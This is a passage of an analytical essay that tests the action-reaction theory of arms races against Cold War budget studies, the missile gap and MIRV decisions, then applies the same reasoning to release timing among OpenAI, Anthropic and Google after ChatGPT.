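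The test could still have missed small reactions. If the true figures were two standard errors above the estimates for the whole period, an extra Soviet dollar would raise American spending by about 5 cents, and an extra American dollar would raise Soviet spending by about 6 cents the next year. Both are well below the 20 cents that a k of 0.2 would give. However, Soviet spending depended so heavily on the previous year's level that small effects could accumulate. On the same assumption, a lasting one-dollar rise in American spending would raise Soviet spending by 45 cents after about ten years and by about 90 cents eventually. American spending depended less on the previous year's level, and the same calculation gives an eventual rise of only 13 cents. Any American reaction to Soviet offensive spending was therefore probably small, but the test cannot rule out a slow Soviet effort to catch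 up.

The budgets look a little like a delayed Soviet effort to catch up. Offensive strategic weapons took between 12 and 18 per cent of American defence spending from 1951 to 1965, and 6 or 7 per cent in the following decade. Their share of Soviet defence spending averaged 3 per cent in 1951–55 and 7 per cent in 1956–60, then stayed at 12 or 13 per cent until 1975. Kugler and colleagues remark that the two countries seem to have made about the same effort at different times, but they had decided that a response which took more than five years did not count as effective competition. That rule is too strict for a test of reaction, though it is reasonable for judging whether a country could protect itself in time. A government that spends the 1960s building what its rival built in the 1950s may still be reacting to that rival. The same shares would also appear if the Soviet Union had only become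 able to afford the weapons later.

The study also left out McNamara's main worry, that a missile defence on one side would lead to more offensive missiles on the other. Kugler and colleagues excluded spending on missile defences because neither country had deployed many and their effectiveness was doubtful. A Soviet missile bought to overwhelm an American defence, or an American warhead bought to get past a Soviet one, would therefore appear in their figures as spending with no foreign cause.

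Their largest claim was that nuclear deterrence was probably not taking place, because the superpowers were not reacting to each other and so one of the conditions for deterrence was missing. That follows only if deterrence requires each side to keep adjusting its spending to the other's. A country that needs to be able to destroy a certain number of cities after an attack may be able to do so with the same submarines for many years, whatever its rival spends.

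### Was this only an American and Soviet result?

Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack, in *The Political Economy of U.S. Military Spending* (1979), also rejected the action-reaction account of American budgets. They traced changes in those budgets to domestic uses of military spending, such as supporting demand in the economy and helping presidents before elections. If they are right, American spending rose and fell for reasons that a comparison with Soviet budgets could not reveal, and these changes would have hidden any modest reaction to Soviet spending.

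Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied Granger's idea most broadly. They tested twelve rivalries commonly described as arms races to see whether each country's spending helped predict the other's. In most of them, the two countries' spending was independent. In the rest they found a connection, but Richardson's equations did not describe it well.

Most of the pairs were known as arms races but failed the test, so a bitter rivalry and two rising budgets are weak evidence of reaction. Most of those governments may still have reacted to their rivals, because in any of the twelve pairs the test can miss a country that reacts in the same year. Governments with good intelligence about their neighbours are the most likely to be missed this way. The majority result also doesn't settle what happened in any single pair. Some of the links the test did find may be accidental. Testing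 twelve pairs in both directions takes twenty-four tests, and at the usual threshold of one false alarm in twenty, about one of them would show a link even if none of the budgets were related.

### Whose figures for Soviet spending?

The Soviet government kept its real military spending secret, so all of these studies had to use a substitute. American intelligence agencies counted Soviet weapons and estimated what they would have cost to produce in the United States. Kugler and colleagues took their series from intelligence documents of 1964, 1969 and 1978 in a congressional committee's files. They acknowledged that the method distorted Soviet spending but argued that a consistent distortion would not affect a test of how spending changed. They also pointed out that American officials used the same distorted estimates to plan their own budgets.

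The second argument works only for American decisions. To test whether Washington was reacting, we need the estimates officials believed at the time, even if they were wrong. A document from 1964 may give a different figure for 1955 from the one officials used in 1955. A test of Soviet reactions needs the amounts Moscow actually spent. An American reconstruction may be smoother than the real budget, because analysts who price a missile force from a count of its launchers will miss a factory's bad year or a sudden transfer of funds. A smooth series is easy to predict from its own past, so some of the 95 per cent in the Soviet row may come from the way the CIA made its estimates.

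Analysts estimating total Soviet defence spending also priced Soviet soldiers at American wages, so whenever Congress raised military pay, estimated Soviet spending rose too. Unless researchers correct for price changes, the two budgets will appear to rise together even if no one in Moscow decided to spend more. Kugler and colleagues avoided most of this problem by concentrating on weapons and using constant prices.

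In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) noted that researchers increasingly doubted that the United States responded to Soviet spending in any significant way, even though officials regularly defended larger budgets as a response to it. They modelled the American budget as the result of several steps of decision-making, and included a new estimate of Soviet spending and American public opinion. With these included, they found that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending. They attributed to this reaction a "very substantial portion" of the increase in American military spending after 1978. In 1982 prices, American military purchases rose by 44 per cent, from about $151 billion in 1978 to $218 billion in 1984.

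This is the best statistical evidence that Soviet spending, or at least the American perception of it, drove American budgets. It need not contradict the earlier study, which ended in 1976 and covered only offensive strategic weapons. Kugler and colleagues had suggested that the United States might have felt secure in its early lead and waited to compete until the lead was gone. If so, k was close to zero for most of the 1960s and positive by 1980, and an equation with a single k for the whole Cold War would not describe either period accurately.

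American estimates of Soviet spending may have been too high, though. In January 1982 the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, used a chart comparing the two countries' military spending to argue for a very large peacetime increase. About a year later, the American press reported that CIA analysts now thought Soviet defence spending had grown by much less than 5 per cent a year since 1979, and that some of them believed it might not be growing at all. If those analysts were right, part of the American increase was a reaction to Soviet growth that had not taken place. McNamara's theory allows for this, since it begins with officials who overestimate the enemy. But the increase may also have had domestic causes, because an administration that already wanted more weapons would have welcomed a high estimate. It is hard to tell from a statistical model whether officials wanted the increase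 because of the estimate or only used the estimate to persuade Congress.

Correa and Kim (1992), in *A Causal Analysis of the Defense Expenditures of the USA and the USSR*, reached almost the opposite result. They complained that most earlier studies had assumed the causal links they were supposed to test, and that the rest had considered very few causes. Using elementary methods in what they called "somewhat unorthodox ways", they found that only the Soviets responded to the other side. Inertia and domestic politics determined American spending, while inertia and relations with the United States determined Soviet spending.

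"Relations with the United States" is a wider category than American weapons. A crisis over Berlin or a failed summit could lead Moscow to spend more without any change in American forces, which would not be the action-reaction process McNamara described. Still, a finding that the Soviet Union was the more responsive side fits the slow Soviet catching-up that the 1980 test could not exclude. On the American side, Correa and Kim disagree outright with Ostrom and Marra, probably in large part because they chose different variables. Most models, for example, treat public opinion as a domestic cause. But if voters want a larger budget because they have read that the Soviets are ahead, a model that attributes the increase to public opinion will miss a reaction to the Soviet Union.

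### What if both governments looked ahead?

The test did not detect the reaction of the country in the invented example because that country knew its rival's plans. Economists call the general version of this idea rational expectations. Under this theory, people making forecasts use all the information they have, so their mistakes follow no pattern they could have noticed and corrected. A government with rational expectations about its rival builds every foreseeable change into its budget in advance and changes its plans only when the rival surprises it.

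McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, looked for this behaviour with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each series from the past values of all the series. Their series were American and Soviet military spending, the hostility of the two countries' diplomacy, and American national output. They concluded that the two governments behaved approximately like single rational actors who could forecast each other's conduct.

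They proposed that the forecasts affect budgets through domestic politics, a process they called "sophisticated reaction". People who argue over the budget in each capital use information about future threats and economic costs to influence one another, so each country's internal debate connects it to its rival. If this explanation is right, the earlier tests were partly mistaken in treating domestic and foreign causes as competing explanations, since a domestic lobby may succeed only because of what the rival has done.

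They also found that after an unexpected shock, military spending in both countries rose and fell in cycles, with a shorter cycle in the United States. This would help explain why others had found so little. If two budgets respond to the same event but cycle at different speeds, they will move together in some years and in opposite directions in others. A test for one fixed delay averages over both kinds of year and may detect no link.

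Rational expectations and complete independence are hard to tell apart because they predict some of the same results. In both cases, the rival's past spending may add little to a forecast. A surprise in the rival's spending should change a government's budget under rational expectations but not under independence. But in a vector autoregression, a surprise is whatever the equations failed to predict, and officials may have had far more information than the equations use, or far less. Annual data also don't show which government moved first within a year, so if both budgets come out higher than predicted, the analyst has to assume an order.

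McGinnis and Williams therefore show that the budgets are compatible with two governments that watched and anticipated each other. This matters because many readers had taken the weak results of earlier tests as proof that the governments did not. But it does not show that American spending would have been different if the Soviet Union had spent less.

### One type of weapon at a time

Tests of total budgets can also miss a reaction that comes when expected, because a country may respond by moving money between weapons. Suppose a rival spends 10 more on submarines, and a country responds by spending 5 more on its own submarines and 5 less on bombers. Its total does not change, so a test of total budgets will not find the response, however good the data. The American move from bombers to missiles was a shift of this kind.

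Adam Aboughoushe's doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (1992), started from the observation that most statistical research had found no arms race between the superpowers, although the standard theory of deterrence implied that there should have been one. Aboughoushe argues that an arms race consists of several smaller races, each between a weapon and whatever the other side deploys to counter it. The thesis tests for these races with a model that combines game theory, rational expectations, and stock adjustment, in which a country moves gradually towards the number of weapons it wants. The data are numbers of deployed warheads, which avoids having to price Soviet weapons in dollars.

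The results differ sharply between sets of warheads. For warheads on intercontinental missiles between 1960 and 1971, Aboughoushe found a strong interaction, though the two countries responded to each other differently. For warheads on submarines between 1972 and 1987, the estimates support an action-reaction race. For all strategic warheads on missiles, submarines and bombers combined, there was no interaction between 1967 and 1984.

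The third result, that the same model showed no connection in the combined totals, suggests that adding the weapons together does hide one. A more elaborate model can often detect a connection that simpler models missed merely because it is more flexible, but flexibility alone would probably have produced a connection in the totals too.

Still, the three tests cover only 12, 16 and 18 years, which are very short series for a model with so many parts. The thesis uses the years in which each weapon dominated military planning, and different periods might have given different results. The buildups may also have had a common cause. Both countries learned to put several warheads on one missile in the 1970s, so submarine warheads would have multiplied on both sides even if neither country had been reacting to the other. Warheads also enter service years after a government decides to buy them, so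 the order of deployment may not match the order of the decisions.

David Kinsella also moved away from total budgets. In studies of the weapons that the superpowers supplied to rival states in the Third World, he found that the two suppliers did interact. Reactions should be easier to detect in arms shipments than in a budget that covers everything from submarines to pensions, because each shipment has a known recipient and the other supplier can respond with its own within months. But arming a client also costs much less than building a strategic force, and a government that responds readily in one field may not do so in the other.

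### Which version of the hypothesis survives?

Better statistical methods could not have settled everything, because the Cold War produced too little data. The forty annual American budgets from 1948 to 1987 contain only three large increases. Military purchases tripled between 1950 and 1953, during the Korean War, rose by almost two-fifths between 1965 and 1968, during the Vietnam War, and climbed again after 1978. Any estimate of how Washington responded to Moscow depends heavily on how the researcher treats these three episodes. When Kugler and colleagues left out four unusual years, three of them from 1952 to 1954, the share of American variation that their equation explained rose from 72 to 92 per cent. With so few episodes, a study that includes the 1980s can easily reach a different conclusion from one that stops in 1976, even if neither contains a mistake.

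Despite these limits, the tests are strong evidence against the version of the action-reaction hypothesis in which each superpower watched the other's spending and promptly matched a good part of any increase. If they had done so, American strategic spending should have risen with Soviet spending after the mid-1960s, but it fell. Richardson's equations, with constants fixed for decades, also did badly in nearly every study that tried them. McNamara's claim that one side's build-up would "necessarily" produce a reaction is hard to reconcile with these results, unless the reactions left total spending unchanged.

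The tests do not rule out the weaker claim that each government often bought particular weapons because of what the other had or was expected to have. Either government could have bought such weapons early or in place of others within the same budget, and the United States could have been reacting to a mistaken intelligence estimate. The Soviet Union could also have spent ten or fifteen years matching a force that the United States had already finished building. Each of these possibilities has some statistical support, but none has been confirmed by several studies using the same data. They also make the claim harder to refute, because a defender can always say that the reaction came early, late or elsewhere in the budget. Records of the decisions are a better check on such explanations than another regression.

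The budgets are more informative about restraint. Between 1961–65 and 1966–70, American spending on offensive strategic forces fell from 1.2 to 0.5 per cent of national output, a larger cut than most advocates of arms control would have dared to propose. The Soviet share fell only from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent, and because the Soviet economy was growing, actual spending may not have fallen at all. If the Soviets had cut their share in the same proportion as the Americans, it would have fallen to about 1.3 per cent. They may not have seen the American decline as restraint, because the United States was still putting new missiles into service while it saved money on old bombers.

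## Did particular weapons answer particular weapons?

A budget series dates each purchase only by the year in which the government spent the money. The records of a single decision can also show when the rival acted, when the news arrived, when officials decided to buy, and what they had been planning before they heard. If officials decided before the rival moved, only an expectation of the move can have influenced them. If the news came first and the plan stayed the same, they did not react, whatever they said in public. Their public statements are weaker evidence than the dates, because people asking for money use the argument most likely to get it.

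### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961, and they kept roughly that estimate through the November presidential election. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, which they later lowered again. These figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal account that Howard Stoertz, an agency official, drafted in 1968. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first Soviet missile entered service in January 1960, four months after the first American one,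 and the Soviets had only two by the end of that year.

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile because they could follow its test flights. They could not watch the factories or most of the country, so they reasoned that a lack of evidence of deployment did not prove that no missiles had been deployed. Stoertz writes that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. At some point in 1958, the Soviet Union decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome first missiles and work on a better design. The analysts missed this decision, and for about three years the United States prepared for a force that the Soviet Union had decided not to build.

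The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggling to make policy against what they believed was a growing Soviet lead, and the United States began a crash programme of missile building. The Americans never had fewer missiles than the Soviets, so their buildup looks like a reaction only when it is compared with their estimates of Soviet missiles rather than the actual number.

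If the forecasts had been the only reason for the American programme, it should have shrunk when they were corrected downward in September 1961. It kept growing. McNamara advised Kennedy to "double it and buy it" in December 1962, fifteen months later, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The planners still had a reason to insure against a larger Soviet force, because the agencies expected Soviet numbers to rise once the better missile was ready. But an intelligence estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the Soviet force in mid-1964 at only 205 to 235 launchers. Fear of Soviet missiles therefore explains the programme's hurried start much better than its final size.

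Some of the people who spread the high figures also gained from them. The Air Force consistently forecast more Soviet missiles than the CIA did, and a larger threat strengthened its case for missiles of its own. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped them both by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number didn't matter much as long as "Americans believed in our power". Americans did believe in Soviet power, and by the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many long-range missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s on missiles with several warheads.

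### The defence of Moscow and the multiple warhead

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow. Its interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* explains that the defence could not deal with decoys, and that American missiles with several warheads each could overwhelm it at a low cost compared with expanding it. These were the missiles known as MIRVs, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles", which can send each warhead to a different target. Many people have concluded that the United States invented them because of Moscow's defence. The dates, most of them from *The Origin of MIRV*, make that doubtful:

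| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Planners choosing targets for the Minuteman II missile find more targets than missiles |
| 1962 | The Air Force asks for a new warhead, the Mark 12, at first without independent aiming |
| November 1963 | The Navy begins to define a new submarine missile that can get through to defended cities |
| Autumn 1964 | The Pentagon decides to develop independently aimed warheads for both services |
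| 1969 | The Soviet government approves a heavy missile with independently aimed warheads |
| 1970–71 | The United States deploys Minuteman III and the Navy's Poseidon |
| 1972 | A treaty restricts both sides' missile defences |
| 1974–75 | The Soviet Union deploys its first MIRVed missiles |

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had "originally generated" the idea of multiple warheads to cover more targets, and had then found that it would work equally well against a defence. Paul Nitze, another Pentagon official, gave Congress an example in 1967 that shows why the idea appealed to them. Ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets as a single 10-megaton warhead, and between 1.2 and 1.7 times as many hardened silos. They would have this advantage even if the enemy had no defence.

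Melvin Laird, President Nixon's Secretary of Defense, went further in March 1969. He told senators that the programme "was not related to Galosh", because Congress had been funding its research before anyone in Washington knew Galosh existed. Laird was speaking at hearings on missile defence, where admitting that one side's defences lead the other to add warheads would have helped opponents of an American system. But his argument rests on when the money was spent, which doesn't depend on his motives.

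The dates do not rule out anticipation. The Navy was looking for a way past Soviet defences in November 1963, a year before it received orders to use independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). Richard Garwin, a physicist who took part in many of these debates, recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs because the Soviets might one day build a defence. A good enough radar might be able to tell decoys from warheads, but a defence would certainly have to counter any extra warheads. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes a second answer from Foster, who told a House committee in 1969 that the United States had to "hedge against the installation of a Galosh or improved ABM".

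McNamara also had a domestic reason, since the services were asking for many more missiles and he could refuse their requests if each missile already planned would hit several targets.

The 1972 treaty removed most of the threat from Soviet defences just as the Americans were deploying MIRVs. According to Garwin, "we did not really consider giving them up." A government may keep a weapon simply because it has paid for it, so the decision to keep MIRVs is not decisive evidence on its own. But together with the planners' shortage of missiles in 1961–62 and McNamara's wish to limit the number of missiles, it suggests that the United States would have built MIRVs at about the same time without the Soviet defences. The expectation of a defence probably did more to shape the Navy's missile than the Air Force's.

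The Soviet MIRV is a clearer case of reaction. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, two Russian specialists writing in a Stimson Center volume, *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, put the American deployment first among the influences on Soviet missile building, along with the wish not to fall behind. They also say the Soviet Union wanted to get past the defence it expected the United States to build. Moscow approved its heavy MIRVed missile five years after the American decision and a year before the first American deployment, so a statistical test based on deployment dates would use the wrong delay. When the treaty removed the prospect of a large American defence, the Soviets kept their MIRVs too.

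### Services, laboratories and budget routines

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought that to explain why a weapon existed, one had to study the history of its programme, including the service that wanted it and the laboratory that designed it, rather than reason from first principles. In an article reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), he complained that critics had used a "simple (and incorrect)" version of action-reaction theory against missile defence and multiple warheads in 1968–70, and were now using it against MX, a large new American missile.

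The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison offered a more general theory. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis, he argued that a government's apparent choice may result from organisations following their usual routines, or from bargaining between officials who want different things. He and Frederic Morris applied the argument to weapons in a 1975 essay. On this view, a service asks for successors to the weapons it already operates, a laboratory proposes what it knows how to build, each year's budget starts from the last, and the enemy matters mainly as a justification for the requests.

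The American MIRV does not fit the simplest form of this account, in which services get the weapons they want. The Stimson Center's chapter on the United States reports that much of the Air Force resisted MIRVs. Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and land-based missiles, disliked exchanging one large warhead for several small ones, and the staff saw that MIRVs would ruin their case for more Minuteman missiles. They accepted MIRVs only after they had lost that case and McNamara's office had agreed to pay for a separate large warhead. Harold Brown, then a civilian official under McNamara, reportedly had to persuade the Joint Chiefs. The episode fits the bargaining that Allison describes, with the civilians as the stronger party.

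Herbert York, a physicist who had earlier held Foster's job, gave more weight to the laboratories. He traced MIRVs to several separate lines of engineering, including a rocket stage that could release satellites into different orbits, and concluded that stopping any one of them would have made little difference. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that technical ability was not enough, since the Soviets had shown a similar ability in their early flights to Venus without going on to build a multiple warhead.

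The best evidence for Gray and Allison comes from the Soviet side. Two design bureaus, under Vladimir Utkin and Vladimir Chelomei, developed competing MIRVed missiles of the lighter class. Soviet leaders first planned to choose between them on paper, but the bureaus' patrons in the leadership prevented it. The leaders then postponed the choice until after flight tests, which ran from late 1972 to October 1975, and finally accepted both. When military experts proposed modernising only one of the two, the leaders ignored them. An American programme may explain why the Soviet Union wanted a MIRVed missile, but not why it deployed two that did much the same job.

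### The Soviet build-up

The United States had meanwhile stopped adding launchers. It halved its Minuteman programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, and stayed at 1,054 intercontinental missiles. If rivals match each other's restraint, the Soviet force should have stopped growing at about the same size.

The Soviet force grew well past the American number of intercontinental missiles. It had an estimated 205 to 235 launchers in 1964. This rose to 1,254 modern missiles in 1970 and 1,416 in 1976, then stayed at about 1,400 until 1990. The figures from 1970 on come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) uses them to reconstruct the Soviet programme. The number of Soviet warheads kept rising after the number of missiles levelled off. In 1975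 each country had about 2,200 warheads on its intercontinental missiles. Over the next five years the American total did not change, while the Soviet total more than doubled.

Harold Brown's remark about Soviet building seems to describe this, but it circulates in two versions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* quotes Brown as saying "when we stop building, they build." Trachtenberg and colleagues quote him as saying "when we cut, they build" and cite a page of the House Budget Committee's 1979 hearings, so their wording is better supported. In their version Brown was talking about money, since he began by saying that Soviet spending "has shown no response to U.S. restraint".

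The difference matters because the United States had cut its strategic spending but had not stopped building. Its launcher numbers stayed level in the early 1970s, but MIRVs roughly doubled the number of warheads on its land-based missiles, and by one count its submarines came to carry more than 5,000 warheads. After 1975 the land-based warhead total levelled off too, but engineers were making the missiles more accurate and preparing larger warheads for 300 of them. Brown's remark also leaves out how fast the Soviets built in each case, which matters because a country with its own strong motive may build every year and still build faster when its rival builds.

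The stronger evidence that the Soviet Union did not return American restraint is the date of its plan. Podvig describes an argument among Soviet military, industrial and political leaders in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". They disagreed over whether to keep vulnerable missiles, useful only in a first strike, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose MIRVed missiles in hardened silos, and planned for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s. The growth that alarmed Washington after 1975 largely followed this plan. American restraint in those years did not slow it, and there is little sign that American building sped it up. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the military industry and the lack of anyone able to restrain it.

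The interviews with former Soviet officials in the Pentagon's 1995 study partly support him. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised them in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Industry delivered more weapons than the services asked for, and its managers opposed cuts because they would cause unemployment. When Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the defence industry, became Defence Minister, one general felt that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". But soldiers have an obvious interest in blaming the industrialists, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely convinced.

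The same officials also said they had feared the United States. Almost all believed it was preparing to strike first, and some took the weak protection of American silos as proof, since missiles that could not survive an attack seemed useful only for a first strike. They wanted more intercontinental missiles than the Americans had because they thought Washington was trying to keep its lead. These missiles also suited them better than submarines because they were cheaper and less hampered by Soviet geography. So the Soviet Union does seem to have reacted to American forces, but only when it drew up a plan for the next decade or more, and its factories kept to their schedules between plans.

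Podvig's evidence also weakens Richard Perle's suggestion that the United States encouraged the Soviets by stopping at 1,000 Minuteman silos, which gave them a fixed set of targets. A country that wanted to destroy those silos would have put accuracy first. The Soviets put far more effort into protecting their own missiles, and in the late 1970s they decided against deploying a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate.

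American intelligence nevertheless credited them with that accuracy. After 1976 it assumed that half the warheads from the first Soviet MIRVed missiles would land within about 400 metres of their targets, while Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres. For the improved models it estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners counted on 350 to 400. It also expected the Soviets to have about 10,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by 1988, far more than their plan allowed for. These forecasts were too high, unlike the low ones Wohlstetter had counted from the 1960s, and the largest errors concerned missile quality, which he had left out.

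The fear that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of the Minuteman force, known as the "window of vulnerability", helped to justify MX and a more accurate submarine missile, Trident II. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that ability in 1991. Americans had overestimated the Soviet threat, as they had in the missile gap, but this time the missiles existed and the error was about what they could do. The forecasts again explain only part of the American response. The Stimson Center's chapter traces both weapons to the end of the Nixon administration, before the alarm peaked.

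### The 2021 review and the declassified histories

In a 2021 National Institute for Public Policy review, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne examine American decisions from the late 1960s to 2020, including those on missile defence, limited nuclear strikes and the build-up of the 1980s. For each decision, they compare what critics predicted with what followed. They conclude that the United States never led an action-reaction arms race. They also argue for the "much-delayed" modernisation of American nuclear forces.

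Their examples of American restraint that Moscow did not return are hard to dismiss. In proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Payne recalls that opponents of missile defence had promised that the Soviets would stop deploying intercontinental missiles if the United States gave up its defences. The number of Soviet launchers did level off a few years after the 1972 treaty, but the warheads on them multiplied. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the reviewers that when the United States later returned to one warhead per land-based missile, Moscow did not follow. In these cases Washington acted alone or hoped for more than it had negotiated. By contrast, the limits on missile defence that both governments signed held for decades.

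The review is less persuasive as a case against reaction in general. It disputes the idea of a race led by the United States, but much of its evidence shows American officials changing policy because of what the Soviets had built, which is a reaction to a Soviet action. It also reports cases in which American inaction led to Soviet action, and that too would be a reaction.

The Stimson Center's American chapter uses declassified records to make the best case for outside influence. It examines the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations' decisions to build missiles that could destroy hardened silos, and finds that domestic politics obstructed them more often than it helped. Congress held back money for accuracy, and Air Force officers preferred to spend on bombers. Presidents and their advisers persisted because they believed that the Soviet Union, the NATO allies and other countries were watching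 the nuclear balance. But they were reacting to the whole rivalry, and such a reaction is much harder to date than a response to one weapon.

Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a finding from the Pentagon's own history of the competition, by May, Steinbruner, Wolfe and Goldberg, that no sweeping generalisation about action-reaction cycles survives a close look at the order of events. The same sentence also rejects "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of science as general explanations, so it gives no more support to the view that the Soviets simply followed their own plan. The history grew out of a study that the Secretary of Defense requested in the summer of 1974 (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*).

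## What do the responses to ChatGPT and later launches show?

The evidence shows fairly well that rivals changed what OpenAI and Google did in the winter of 2022–23, but most of the later episodes are less clear. This evidence is thinner than the record on multiple warheads. No AI company's records have been declassified, so the sources on release decisions are a handful of internal memos that reporters have obtained, public statements by executives with a company to defend, and the recollections of anonymous employees. Sometimes the only evidence is that one launch came soon after another.

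### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The launch may itself have been a reaction to a rival, although people usually treat it as the first move in the race between AI companies. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to hurry out a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The full text in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah dates the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot to mid-November. It adds that OpenAI had earlier considered launching an assistant in March 2023, together with its much stronger GPT-4.

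Kevin Roose of the New York Times had told a similar story in a column of 3 February 2023, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that the company had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, its executives changed their minds and gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by launching chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought users' feedback would help them improve GPT-4.

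Roose wrote two months after the launch, when the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic was not yet public. By June 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares, and their rivalry was the subject of the Reuters article. The fear of rivals appears in both accounts, so it is fairly well supported. The claim that the rival was Anthropic appears only in the later one. Some of the same people may have spoken to both reporters, so the accounts may not be independent.

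A third account does not involve rival chatbots. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn to work on more specialised products. They reversed course in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, was setting off a rush of interest in AI. Those products' failure is a domestic explanation, in the sense used for Cold War budgets. Stable Diffusion looks more like a common cause, because its popularity showed every lab at once that the public wanted such tools.

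Both reasons may explain why OpenAI went back to the chatbot in November, but neither explains the two-week deadline. GPT-4 was due within months, so wanting feedback gave OpenAI some reason to hurry, but hardly enough to set a deadline that short. Fear that someone else was about to launch explains the deadline best.

Roose's sources counted thirteen days from the order to the launch of ChatGPT, while Nick Turley, who worked on the original version and now runs the product, told Lenny's Newsletter that it was a ten-day sprint. In that time, OpenAI's staff updated an unreleased chatbot that used an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. According to Reuters, other employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was reportedly building a chat interface.

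OpenAI would very probably have released a chatbot even without the rumour about Anthropic. The rumour seems to have brought the launch forward by three or four months and led the company to use an older model. That still counts as a reaction, and it mattered because ChatGPT had more than 30 million users by early February, before GPT-4 was released.

### The chatbot Anthropic was holding back

The rumour was true, as Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, had finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time magazine, chief executive Dario Amodei decided to keep Claude for internal safety testing, although a launch could have made the company famous. Anthropic introduced Claude to the public in March 2023. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a few partners, including the software company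 Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora, had been testing it for months by then.

Anthropic has given two explanations for the wait. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), it wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". NDTV reported that he said much the same on a podcast in February 2026.

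Fear of a race is not among the reasons in the 2023 statement for holding Claude back. The statement does include a warning that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, so the motive is plausible. But Amodei was speaking after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, when it was flattering to have stayed out of the race on principle. Safety research is the better-supported reason for holding Claude back.

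OpenAI hurried to get ahead of a launch that Anthropic had decided to put off, much as American planners during the missile gap prepared for a force that the Soviet Union had decided not to build. In each case, some news of the rival's technology got out, but its decision to hold back stayed secret. OpenAI's fear was more reasonable than the Americans' had been, because Claude already existed and Anthropic might have launched first. A six-month delay from the summer would have ended around the turn of the year, before GPT-4 was due.

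ChatGPT then influenced the release of Claude. Anthropic says it released Claude once its lead over the best public models had shrunk, partly because of ChatGPT. A test based only on release dates, November for ChatGPT and March for Claude, would correctly show Anthropic following OpenAI, but would leave out the earlier step, in which the unreleased Claude apparently hastened ChatGPT. Statistical tests of Cold War budgets had the same weakness when governments acted on what they expected from their rivals.

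### What Google changed and what it already had

Google first responded to ChatGPT by reassigning staff. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that the launch had led Google's management to declare a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper obtained, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to deal with the threat. Google moved teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products. This work was to continue until a conference expected in May.

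Pichai later denied issuing a code red. According to Search Engine Journal, he told an interviewer that other people at Google had probably sent emails using the phrase, and confirmed that he had been urging teams to move fast. His denial concerns only the label and who used it. The evidence for the reassignments is a document and a recording from the time, which is better evidence than anyone has published about OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT.

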